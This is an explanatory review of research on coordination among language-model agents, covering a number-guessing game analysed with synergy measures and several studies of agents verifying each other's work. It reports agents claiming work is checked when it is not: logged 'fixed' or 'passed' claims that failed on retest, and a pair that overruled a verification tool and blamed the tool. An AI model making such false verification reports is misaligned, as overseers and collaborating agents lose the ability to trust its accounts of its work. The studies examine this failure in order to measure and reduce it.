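Suppose the target is 100 and all ten agents guess 5. The sum is 50, which is too low. If all ten move to 15, the sum is 150, which is too high. If only five move, the sum is exactly 100. Settling which five should move is hard because the agents have the same instructions and feedback, so whatever leads one to move will probably lead the others to move too.

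With a target of 100, the group could also succeed if everyone guessed 10. Riedl gives 55 as an example of a target that identical guesses cannot reach. Ten guesses of 5 make 50 and ten guesses of 6 make 60, so the group swings back and forth until some agents stay low while others stay high.

Luck can also break the tie. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature (which controls how random a model's outputs are) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. A group can therefore win because its guesses happen to differ, so a win alone is poor evidence that the agents have taken on roles.

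### Synergy and redundancy

To look for roles more directly, Riedl used information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount of uncertainty about $Y$ that disappears when one learns $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. Here are four cases with two fair coins, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

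| What $Y$ is | Bits from $X_1$ alone | Bits from $X_2$ alone | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two independent coins differ (exclusive-or) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The result of two coins that always match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The full results of two independent coins | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whether two independent coins both show heads | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The exclusive-or case is pure *synergy*, because neither coin alone gives any information about $Y$, but the two together determine it. The matching coins are pure *redundancy*, because both give the same bit.

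Most cases are mixed. *Partial information decomposition* splits the total into a redundant part, a part unique to each source and a synergistic part:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn},$$

with $I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so someone has to choose a definition for one of the parts.

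The amount of synergy depends on which definition is used. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. When the question is whether both coins show heads, this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) define synergy as the most one could reveal about $Y$ without revealing anything about either coin alone, and they get 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case.

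### Measuring a group

Riedl converts each guess into its deviation from an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 100, a guess of 15 becomes +5. The sum of these deviations in round $t$ is the group's error, $V_t$. Riedl then sorts all the values into "high" and "low" and computes three measures.

The *practical criterion* compares how well the group's error predicts the next error with how well the individual guesses do:

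$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s deviation in round $t$. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, devised this criterion for complex systems in general. One of their examples is a set of switches that flip at random, except that the number of switches that are on tends to stay odd or stay even. No single switch predicts anything, but the odd-or-even property predicts itself. If it always carries over, $S = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

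Redundancy can push the score far below zero. If ten agents are exact copies and each predicts the next error perfectly, then $S = 1 - 10 = -9$, because the sum counts the same bit ten times. This can hide synergy. If the group's state also has a second bit that depends on all ten agents jointly, as in the switch example, then $S = 2 - 10 = -8$, even though the group has a full bit of synergy. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy, though a positive score is a sign of it.

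Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back what the sum has counted too often. Their simplest correction adds $n-1$ times the information that all $n$ parts share. In the two examples above, it adds 9, which gives the right answers of 0 for the copies and 1 for the group with the hidden bit. More elaborate versions also correct for information that only some of the parts share.

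The *pairwise measure*, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, calculates for each pair of agents the synergy between their present guesses in predicting their joint future guesses. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. The measure doesn't require choosing a group-level quantity such as the error, but it misses patterns that involve three or more agents.

A more serious problem is that the smaller-amount rule can assign synergy to two agents that don't interact. If each agent ignores the other and repeats its own previous choice, their joint future is the third row of the coin table. Intuitively, each agent contributes one unique bit, but the rule gives one bit of redundancy and therefore one bit of synergy. Riedl's main analysis uses a somewhat different rule, which gives the same result here. So agents with steady habits of their own can raise the pairwise score, and it is unclear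 how much of the measured synergy comes from this.

The *triplet measures* return to the group's error. $I_3$ is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the next error, and

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12}, I_{13}, I_{23})$$

is what the trio adds to its most informative pair. A high $I_3$ means that the guesses are closely tied to the group's result, but copies would achieve that too. $G_3$ is the one that rises when three agents carry something that no two of them do.

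### Two null models

Estimates from short games are noisy and tend to be too high, so a score means little without a comparison. Riedl repeatedly shuffles the data in ways that destroy a particular kind of structure, recalculates the score each time and checks whether the real game scores higher than the shuffled versions.

Take two agents whose guesses should add up to 20:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
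|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Agent B | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent B, shifted by one round | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Sum after the shift | 16 | 24 | 16 | 24 |

*Shuffling identities* swaps guesses between agents within a round. This keeps the sums at 20 but removes the record of who made which guess. If a score drops after this shuffle, it depended on agents behaving in their own consistent ways. *Shifting in time* moves one agent's series relative to the other's. Each agent keeps its own pattern over time, but the two no longer compensate for each other, so the sums vary.

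The main text of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes the time-based null model this way, but its appendix describes a different procedure, which shuffles blocks of consecutive rounds while keeping all the agents together. In the table, that would leave every sum at 20. This shuffling disrupts the order of the rounds but preserves the fit between agents within each round. A group that beats this null model may therefore have shown only that one round affects the next, which is almost guaranteed in a game with feedback.

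Riedl added a third baseline of simulated agents that follow binary search exactly, always guessing the midpoint of the range still open. These agents usually fail, winning only when the target is divisible by the number of players.

### What the three prompts changed

The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game. The *persona* prompt added a short character description, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The *theory-of-mind* prompt (the psychological term for reasoning about other minds) added a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

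All three prompts, including the plain one, instruct every agent to start with binary search, so the agents aren't left to find their own strategy. Binary search makes a group of identical agents oscillate. The theory-of-mind prompt also tells each agent to consider the others' roles and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If the agents complement each other, they are following an instruction, although the prompt doesn't specify which agents should guess high and which should guess low.

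The success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the agents' behaviour did. Riedl tested whether agents in a group had different average guesses or different trends over time, and found more of these differences with personas and more still with the theory-of-mind prompt. It didn't seem to matter which personas a group had, or how varied they were.

Only the theory-of-mind groups had stable alignment. Their $I_3$ was clearly above its baseline ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$), while in the other two conditions it was indistinguishable from zero. However, $G_3$ was around zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so trios gave no more information about the group's next error than their best pair did. Riedl concludes that the agents settled on a common pattern that was stable but "informationally redundant". This fits poorly with the paper's main finding of "goal-directed complementarity".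 The agents differed from one another and were aligned with the group's result, but neither fact shows that their differences were complementary.

The pairwise measure doesn't settle this either. About 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of theory-of-mind groups had significant pairwise synergy. (Riedl's web summary nevertheless describes this measure as elevated in the theory-of-mind condition.) When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, the result depended on what the analysis subtracted first:

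| Subtracted before testing | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's linear trend | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| The behaviour of simulated binary-search agents | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the second row because binary search is closer to what uncoordinated agents would do in this game. This is reasonable, but the finding reverses when the baseline changes, so it needs a replication in which the researcher chooses the baseline beforehand.

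The theory-of-mind prompt told the agents to think step by step as well as to think about others, so either instruction could account for any effect it had. Comparing it with a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning would show whether thinking about others mattered.

#### Does synergy help a group win?

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). Since $e^{0.24} \approx 1.27$, each additional unit of redundancy increased the effect of synergy on the odds of success by about 27%. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both agreement on the goal and differences between its members.

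Losing groups play longer and have more time to develop structure, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured only the first ten rounds and used weights to correct for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Riedl did not manipulate synergy itself, so something else may have caused both the synergy and the wins.

A *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, suggested that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through synergy (interval about 0 to 7 points, p = 0.053). This result is described as marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix, but "marginal" is more accurate.

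#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt. The figures are for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind prompts, in that order:

| Model | Groups that won | Groups with significant differentiation | Combined p-value, practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% | 0.015 |
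| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% | 0.0002 |

With the plain prompt, the small Llama model's agents differed significantly from one another in 86% of groups, yet 89% of all its groups lost. Differences between agents are therefore not enough to win. Gemini and Qwen3 won most often with personas alone, without the instruction to think about others.

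When the feedback seemed contradictory (8 was too low, but 9 was too high), the Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles and never gave an answer, even when they had noticed that the group was oscillating. Riedl fixed this by adding a line that told agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. But an oscillating group needs agents that keep their guesses steady, so the fix may have supplied some of the coordination that the experiment was meant to measure.

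### What 3.5% can show

For GPT-4.1, only about 3.5% of the groups had a practical criterion with p below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if there were no effect. Yet the combined p-value was below $10^{-16}$ under each of the three prompts.

The two figures can both be right. Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

$$F = -2 \sum_{g} \ln p_g.$$

The sum uses every p-value, including those far above 0.05. With no effect, the typical (geometric mean) p-value is about 0.37. For 200 groups to reach a combined value of $10^{-16}$, the typical p-value has to fall to about 0.18. This can happen when hundreds of groups each score slightly above their shuffled versions, even if hardly any group is significant on its own.

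About 3.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's groups were individually significant, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but its combined p-value was 1. The combined evidence was therefore overwhelming for GPT-4.1 and absent for Llama. This difference must come from how the remaining p-values are distributed, or from how extreme the few smallest ones are.

With 200 shuffles, the lowest non-zero p-value is about 0.005. If the software records a p-value of 0 when a group's real game beats every shuffle, one such group makes $F$ infinite and the combined p-value 0. Riedl has published the code, so another researcher could rule this out by recalculating with a minimum p-value of 1/201.

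A small, widespread effect looks more likely than an error of this kind, because the median score was also positive. It was 0.073 after removing time trends and subtracting the shuffled baseline, though more than a quarter of groups scored below zero. Fisher's method rejects the claim that every group's data match its null model, but it doesn't show how many groups deviate or why.

Agents without roles can deviate too. Imagine three agents that each choose "high" or "low", and suppose that the majority determines the feedback. Each agent follows the feedback with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The group's result then gives 0.064 bits about the next result, and each agent's choice gives 0.017, so

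$$S \approx 0.064 - 3 \times 0.017 = 0.013.$$

The score is positive even though the agents are interchangeable, because the harness broadcasts the group's result, each agent reacts to it a little, and no single choice reveals what the majority did. With enough games like this, the score would beat a null model that scrambles the order of the rounds. Riedl's simulated binary-search agents don't cover this case because they follow the feedback perfectly, but real agents at temperature 1 follow it with some noise. Simulated agents with realistic noise would be a fairer baseline.

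The estimates also rest on very little data. A game of 15 rounds has only 14 transitions from one round to the next, and the pairwise measure spreads them over a table of 16 cells. By a standard approximation, two unrelated variables with four values each would appear to share about 0.46 bits of information in a sample that small. Riedl smooths the counts and subtracts the shuffled median, which should remove much of this bias, but the true signal may be smaller than the amount removed.

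Finally, all of this evidence comes from one game, in which agents could not send messages. It can show that agents adjust to each other through a shared signal, but not that they negotiate roles. Agents that can talk might solve the same problem in one round by counting off.

### Holding still

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language model agents with people in nearly the same game. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and played in groups of 2 to 17. Their prompts named the other players but did not tell them to use binary search. In half the games, the feedback also included the size of the error, such as "too low by 25".

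With that numerical feedback, some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. About 4% of people did so in the smallest groups and 19% in the largest, but no agent did. Most agents changed their guess in nearly every round, and their groups overshot the target. When the sum was 20 too high, human groups lowered it by about 15 on average, and agent groups by about 28.

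This doesn't contradict Riedl's finding of stable differences, because an agent can always guess higher than its peers and still change its number every round. But it weakens Riedl's suggestion that the agents' coordination resembles that of human groups, since the clearest human role, the player who keeps the same number, was missing.

Maini and colleagues also prompted agents in groups of two or three to each develop a consistent role that differed from the others', and told them the group's sum. This mostly made the groups slower. Mixing three models didn't help either, and the mixed groups with four or more players never solved a game with numerical feedback.

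The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by rewarding it for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason, and its probability of doing so rose from near 0 to almost 100%. Groups often did best when the probability of keeping a guess was between those extremes, as one would expect, since a group can't correct its error if no member changes its guess.

People did not outperform every group of agents in Riedl's version of the game, where the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". Groups of 10 to 17 people solved 35% of their games, and the various groups of agents solved between 10% and 45%.

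### Should "emergent" mean "synergistic"?

In their position paper, Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence in AI need a formal test. Researchers use "synergy" for anything from a team outperforming its members to interactions inside a single model, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether something is emergent. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Anyone who claims emergence then has to specify the parts, the outcome and the time scale, and the claim can turn out to be wrong.

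Riedl and Rosas answer several objections, including that simpler measures would do. They agree that simpler measures are often more practical, but point out that ordinary mutual information combines synergy and redundancy, and they see the decomposition mainly as a way to interpret simpler tests. Another objection is that language models, groups of agents and teams of humans and AI are too different for one framework. They reply that this is an empirical question, which their predictions across the three fields can settle.

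The requirement for explicit choices is the strongest part of the proposal. Its definition of emergence is harder to accept. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) instead defines emergence as causes being stronger in a large-scale description of a system than in a detailed one. A system could be emergent under one definition and not the other, so formal definitions alone don't settle the dispute.

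The synergy criterion also excludes some behaviour that most people would call emergent. If agents converge on a common label that nobody prescribed, each agent's choice predicts the group's choice, so the result is redundancy. Conversely, scripted behaviour can meet the criterion. A developer could instruct one agent to publish a random bit and another to publish the exclusive-or of that bit and the answer, which would give the pair a full bit of synergy about the answer. Information measures describe how choices relate, but testing whether an instruction caused the relation requires an experiment that varies the prompt.

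Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a cause, that estimation bias inflates it, and that a positive practical criterion may reflect only the group signal if the individual terms are close to zero. Their checklist also recommends using a second redundancy measure that can give a different result from the first, and testing the method on simple cases with known answers. In one of those cases, the target is the joint outcome of two independent coin flips. Both of Riedl's redundancy rules give a small amount of synergy there, while other rules give none, so repeating the pairwise analysis with one of the other rules would show how much of the reported synergy remains.

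## Checking one another's work

The agents in Riedl's guessing game had no way to check each other. Agents that exchange messages can question a claim, ask for proof or redo the work, but they can also say they have done so when they haven't.

### Four acts that look alike

Suppose an agent reports that its list contains the word "delta" twice. A peer might ask to see the list or, if it already has it, count the occurrences itself or run a search program over it. It might also write "Confirmed, two occurrences" without checking.

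An agent can expose another's mistake by asking for evidence, redoing the work or running an external test. If it simply confirms the result without checking, it won't find any mistake, and an agent that later reads the confirmation may treat the result as settled.

The three useful acts can also fail. Evidence does not help if no one looks at it, a recount from a wrong copy of the list repeats the mistake, and a test does not help if the agents dismiss its result.

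In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), researchers re-tested ten fixes that agents in a working multi-agent system had recorded as done, and 40% of the claims about code failed. Ten claims are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show that log entries such as "fixed" and "passed" are weak evidence that an agent checked the work.

### When each agent holds part of the information

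If each agent sees only part of the material, most checks have to pass through the conversation, where researchers can observe them.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of agents four puzzles of this kind. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and each pair had 30 turns. The researchers ran 100 conversations per puzzle:

| Puzzle | How the work is split | Solved |
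|---|---|---|
| Symbols | One agent sees a sequence of abstract shapes, the other has to reproduce it | 34% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Scene | Each sees a version of a picture with different objects missing | 80% |

In the grid puzzle, both agents had a tool that compared their grid with the target. This external test was the strongest kind of check available in that puzzle. In one conversation the tool reported one remaining difference, but the agents overruled it by agreeing with each other that the grids "perfectly match", and they blamed the discrepancy on "an error in the verification system".

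It is hard to tell how common this is. Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in all 400 conversations, then grouped the 1,621 errors by similarity. The group they named "verification" was the largest, with 34.7% of the errors, but it also includes losing track of the state of the puzzle and blaming the wrong cause. GPT-4o was also judging its own conversations.

Successful conversations were more likely to contain a verification error (89.3%) than unsuccessful ones (70.3%). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs were more active and so had more chances to make recoverable mistakes. The mix of puzzles probably also explains some of the difference, since 61% of these errors came from the grid and scene puzzles, which the agents solved most often. In a regression that adjusted for the puzzle and for other kinds of error, a verification error was associated with a chance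 of failure about 16 percentage points higher, and ignoring feedback with one 34 points higher.

The researchers then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, including "Trust tool results over your intuition". In 200 new conversations, the success rate was 70.5%, up from 60.5%. Any checking that contributed to this gain was scripted by the prompts. The six instructions were always used together, so nobody knows whether the one about tool results helped.

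#### Newer models with a shared board

Some newer agents appear to check each other much more readily. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes groups of agents, running on models labelled Sol, Fable and Gemini, that worked on software problems and posted messages to a shared board. The researchers planted no messages, so every social cue came from the agents. Typically, one agent posted a diagnosis of a particular line of code, and its peers inspected the code or the test before endorsing the diagnosis or changing course. In a case involving the astronomy library Astropy, Sol pointed out a contradiction, Fable checked it independently before telling the others what not to do, and Gemini checked the same state before closing the matter.

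This is cross-verification in the full sense, and it is the best evidence so far that agents do it without a planted prompt from a peer. But besides using models of a different age from those in *PARLEY*, these agents could all open the same files, which makes claims much easier to check. A *PARLEY* agent often had no access to what its partner saw. The usual order of events also doesn't show how many false claims the agents would catch. Measuring that would require planting some.

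#### A verifier that isn't a peer

In an earlier study, *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned a logic puzzle into a game in which two agents sort objects into four bins. Each agent knows only some of the rules (for instance, that two objects belong in the same bin) and can reach only some of the bins. The researchers trained small Llama and Qwen models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, on solutions from a planning program. They also tested GPT-4o without this training.

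When the agents could both volunteer rules and ask for them, the best pair (Llama 3.1 with written reasoning) solved 58.7% of 300 games and GPT-4o solved 51%. Judging from the published error rates, the Llama agents made roughly 1,570 statements but asked only about 150 questions over 6,704 actions. About 60% of the statements were redundant, and about 13% of the questions got no answer. The agents may have asked so few questions because they had learned from a planner's solutions.

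The word "verification" in the paper's title refers to a program in the harness. The harness drew four candidate actions from the agent's model, the program tested them against the rules of the game and what the agent already knew, and the harness used the first valid one. This raised the best pair's success rate to 89.3% and GPT-4o's to 80%. The gain shows how much reliable checking helped these agents, but it isn't evidence that they would check each other, because the program did all the checking.

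The same game also shows why a high success rate is poor evidence of checking. Llama 3.1 agents that could not communicate and wrote out no reasoning solved 84.7% of games without the verifier. They had learned which moves usually came next and kept trying placements. In later games with human partners, an agent of this type made 3.64 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.92 for one that could communicate, and people found its behaviour more confusing.

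### The cost of dividing a problem

How much does a pair lose by having to coordinate? Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, compared a single agent that had a whole puzzle with two copies of the same model that each had part of it:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}},$$

where $s$ is the mean score from 0 to 1. They used 32 puzzles and 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 50 runs for each combination. The single agent also got one chance to review its answer, to make up for the extra passes that a conversation allows.

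On average, pairs scored 28% lower than models working alone. The drop was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on questions about relations such as family trees, and 15% on scheduling and other problems with constraints. Weaker models lost more, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score. On the constraint problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone.

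As a control, Sun and colleagues gave one agent both partial views, unmerged. On spatial puzzles this agent scored 0.699, compared with 0.748 for an agent given the complete puzzle and 0.426 for a pair of agents. Merging the views was therefore fairly easy for a single agent, and most of the loss came from two agents having to merge them through conversation.

#### What goes wrong in the conversations

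A judge model checked each conversation for four behaviours: whether every claim came from information an agent had, whether anyone asked a specific question, whether someone wrote out the combined facts before answering, and whether the other agent redid the work before the conversation ended. Successful pairs did each of these more often. Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of the behaviours, and 13% had all four. Agreement between the judge and human experts was lowest on whether the work was redone, the behaviour most relevant to peer checking.

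Two of the failures show why it helps to distinguish between the kinds of checking. In a maze puzzle, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent combined both agents' views into one map, which showed a particular square as a wall. It then proposed a route through that square, listed the squares on the route to check them, described that square as open, and ended the conversation in the same message. The list looked like a check, but it contradicted the map a few lines above. Comparing the two would have revealed the error, but the other agent never got a turn.

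In the second case, an agent redid the work and still missed the error. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it described its half of a street map, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). Its partner corrected some coordinates but did not question the walls, and later verified the proposed route step by step on a map with walls in the wrong places. Repeating that check could not have exposed the error, but asking for the original grid could have.

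#### Making the agents check

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the conversations by adding four rules to the system prompt:

- cite the source of every quantitative claim
- ask the partner one specific question in the second message
- write out the combined facts before proposing an answer
- end the conversation only after the other agent has shown its own recalculation

The last rule declares replies such as "I agree" or "confirmed" invalid unless a recalculation comes with them. To see which rules mattered, the researchers also left out one at a time:

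| Rules in the prompt | Share of the original loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38.3% |
| No rule on citing sources | 27.7% |
| No rule on asking a question | 18.4% |
| No rule on combining facts | 36.3% |
| No rule on recalculating | 9.9% |

Without compulsory recalculation, the recovery falls by about 28 percentage points, and the remaining 9.9% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of the gain depends on scripted checking. Without compulsory questions, the recovery falls by about 20 points. These effects overlap, since an agent can redo a calculation only if it has the facts, and no run used the recalculation rule alone. Which rule matters most may also depend on the puzzle. Recalculation mattered most for spatial puzzles and questions mattered most for constraint problems, but the uncertainties are large.

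The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper gives the average improvement as 0.079 in one place, but elsewhere gives mean scores of 0.402 before and 0.439 after, a difference of 0.037. The paper doesn't name the models that received the rules.

Even so, the experiment helps explain the original failures. A few sentences in a prompt cannot give a model new abilities, so the agents must often have been able to question and recalculate but did not. Prompts can also suppress questioning, with agents becoming sceptical only after a researcher removes an instruction to be biased.

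### How four agents counted to 18

Training can also change these habits. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to share and request information, then compared them with the original versions on tasks not used in the training.

In one of those tasks, four agents had to count how often the word "delta" occurred among 16 words. Each held four of the words and had three turns to speak. The true counts were:

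| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of "delta" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

With the original Qwen3-8B model, Agent 2 reported two occurrences instead of one. The agents repeated their counts from round to round without showing their words, and all four gave 18 as their final answer.

The agents' answer of 18 is impossible, because there were only 16 words. The paper doesn't explain the answer, but the agents probably added the same counts three times. If the other agents counted correctly, the reported counts were 2, 2, 2 and 0, which total 6, and adding them up over all three rounds gives 18. The agents would then have turned a counting error of one into an error of 13 by treating repeated counts as new information.

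The trained team also made a mistake. Agent 3 reported zero occurrences although it had two. In the second round it repeated the wrong count but also listed its words: delta, delta, beta, epsilon. Agent 1 counted them, corrected the figure and calculated $2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5$. All four agents then gave the right answer.

Agent 3 never noticed its own error, and its second message was as confident as the first. The repair was possible because the message contained the evidence as well as the conclusion. In the original team, Agent 2's peers would have had to ask for its words to find its error, and none of them did.

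#### What the training rewarded

The training used a simpler game. A table rates four options on five attributes as poor, average or good, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. The team has to find the option with the highest total.

At every point, a program calculates $P_i$, the probability that the truly best option is the best one given what agent $i$ has seen and heard. The *team surprisal* is

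$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i.$$

$\Phi$ is high when the agents' information makes the right answer look unlikely. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. Suppose a rating raises $P_i$, the probability that agent $i$ gives to the right answer, from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so $\Phi$ falls by 2 bits in total and the message is worth 2 bits. If everybody already knew the rating, the message would be worth nothing.

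An agent that asks a question earns a reward equal to the value a truthful answer would have. Agents also earn rewards for choosing the option their information favours and for adding up the ratings correctly. An agent earns a reward for a statement only if it has evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. The program penalises invented ratings.

Under these rules, an agent that replies "confirmed" without checking earns no information reward, because the reply changes nobody's information. But an agent that does check and finds no mistake earns none either. The scheme rewards agents for supplying and using evidence, which makes checking possible, but not for checking itself.

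#### What this implies about untrained models

"Untrained" here means without the collaboration training, since all three models had already had ordinary training. Untrained models show these behaviours to very different degrees. On the benchmark that includes the counting task, 55% of the untrained Qwen3-8B agents listed all their data at some point, compared with 65% after collaboration training. In conversations about mathematics, the share of messages with language that corrects an error rose from 2.5% to 11.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 40.1% to 44.4% for Gemma-3-4B.

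The researchers also classified failures using the taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the specification or design, poor coordination between agents, and problems with verification or with ending the task. Across the three models, a judge model found missing or incomplete verification in 51.3% of conversations before training and 45.9% afterwards. Incorrect verification stayed at about 20%.

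The counting example is one selected pair of runs, and other methods did about as well or better on the full benchmark. The original Qwen3-8B scored 63.5%, and the version trained with information rewards scored 68.9%. A version that Chen, Lin and colleagues rewarded only for the team's final result scored 68.3%. An untrained version whose agents first wrote private notes about what their teammates believed scored highest, at 71.7%. The information rewards did produce the highest combined score over all seven benchmarks, so they seem to help in general, but the corrected count in the example doesn't show that they were necessary.

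### Agents that check their own work

Single agents working on a computer almost always check their work, which makes them a good comparison. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that solved tasks by typing commands. The harness's basic prompt contained no instruction to check the work. For every run, judge models identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the state of the computer at that moment and ran the official grader on it to compare the agent's verdict with the grader's result.

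The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. The researchers counted only active attempts to get evidence, such as running the program or inspecting a file, so these were not bare confirmations. The results of the checks were much less impressive:

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
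| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| Average of all ten models | 32% | 61% | 49% | 52% |

When a check reported an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

The small Qwen model detected a larger share of the errors in its solutions than GPT-5.5 did in its own. This doesn't mean Qwen is the better checker, because GPT-5.5 makes fewer mistakes and the ones that remain are probably harder to find. A solution that GPT-5.5 approves is also more likely to be correct, largely because more of its solutions are correct before checking.

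Checking was still worthwhile. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 57% between the first complete solution and the end of the run. But the results suggest that getting agents to check more often solves only part of the problem. An agent that tells its peers "I ran the tests and they pass" may well have run them and still be wrong. A peer that accepts the report without looking at the tests also accepts any errors they missed.

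### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An independent peer should catch some of the errors that an author misses, but fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this overlap matters.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong. A peer flags a share $d$ of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong is

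$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8 \times 0.9}.$$

For 100 answers, this gives:

| Checker | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Peer flags half of the wrong answers | 10 | 8 | 10 | 72 | 12% |
| Peer shares the author's blind spots and flags a fifth | 4 | 8 | 16 | 72 | 18% |

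The second peer raises 12 objections in 100 answers but hardly improves the answers that get through. Only a third of its objections point to real errors, compared with more than half of the first peer's.

Adding checkers of the same kind may not help. If two peers each catch half of the errors independently and the group keeps only answers that neither flags, about 7% of the kept answers are wrong. If the second peer flags exactly the same answers as the first, 12% are wrong, the same as with one peer, although the transcript contains twice as many approvals.

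Real groups often have some form of this problem. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that debating agents typically run on the same base model, and that giving them different prompts doesn't change its weights. This is a reason to expect shared errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

The self-checking results suggest that external tests make shared weights less of a problem. Agents checking their own solutions still detected 61% of the wrong ones. A compiler rejects a faulty program no matter which model wrote it, but an agent that only rereads an argument has no such outside help. Even with tests, an agent that misunderstood the task can repeat its mistake in the test it writes.

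#### Does debate help?

Du, Li and colleagues proposed *multi-agent debate* in 2023. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The procedure is scripted, but it shows what can happen when a harness makes agents read each other's work.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared debate and five other group procedures with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Debate scored almost 10 percentage points higher than the single agent on one programming test. Over all ten benchmarks, though, it scored 74.7% to the single agent's 76.7% and used 1.39 times as many tokens.

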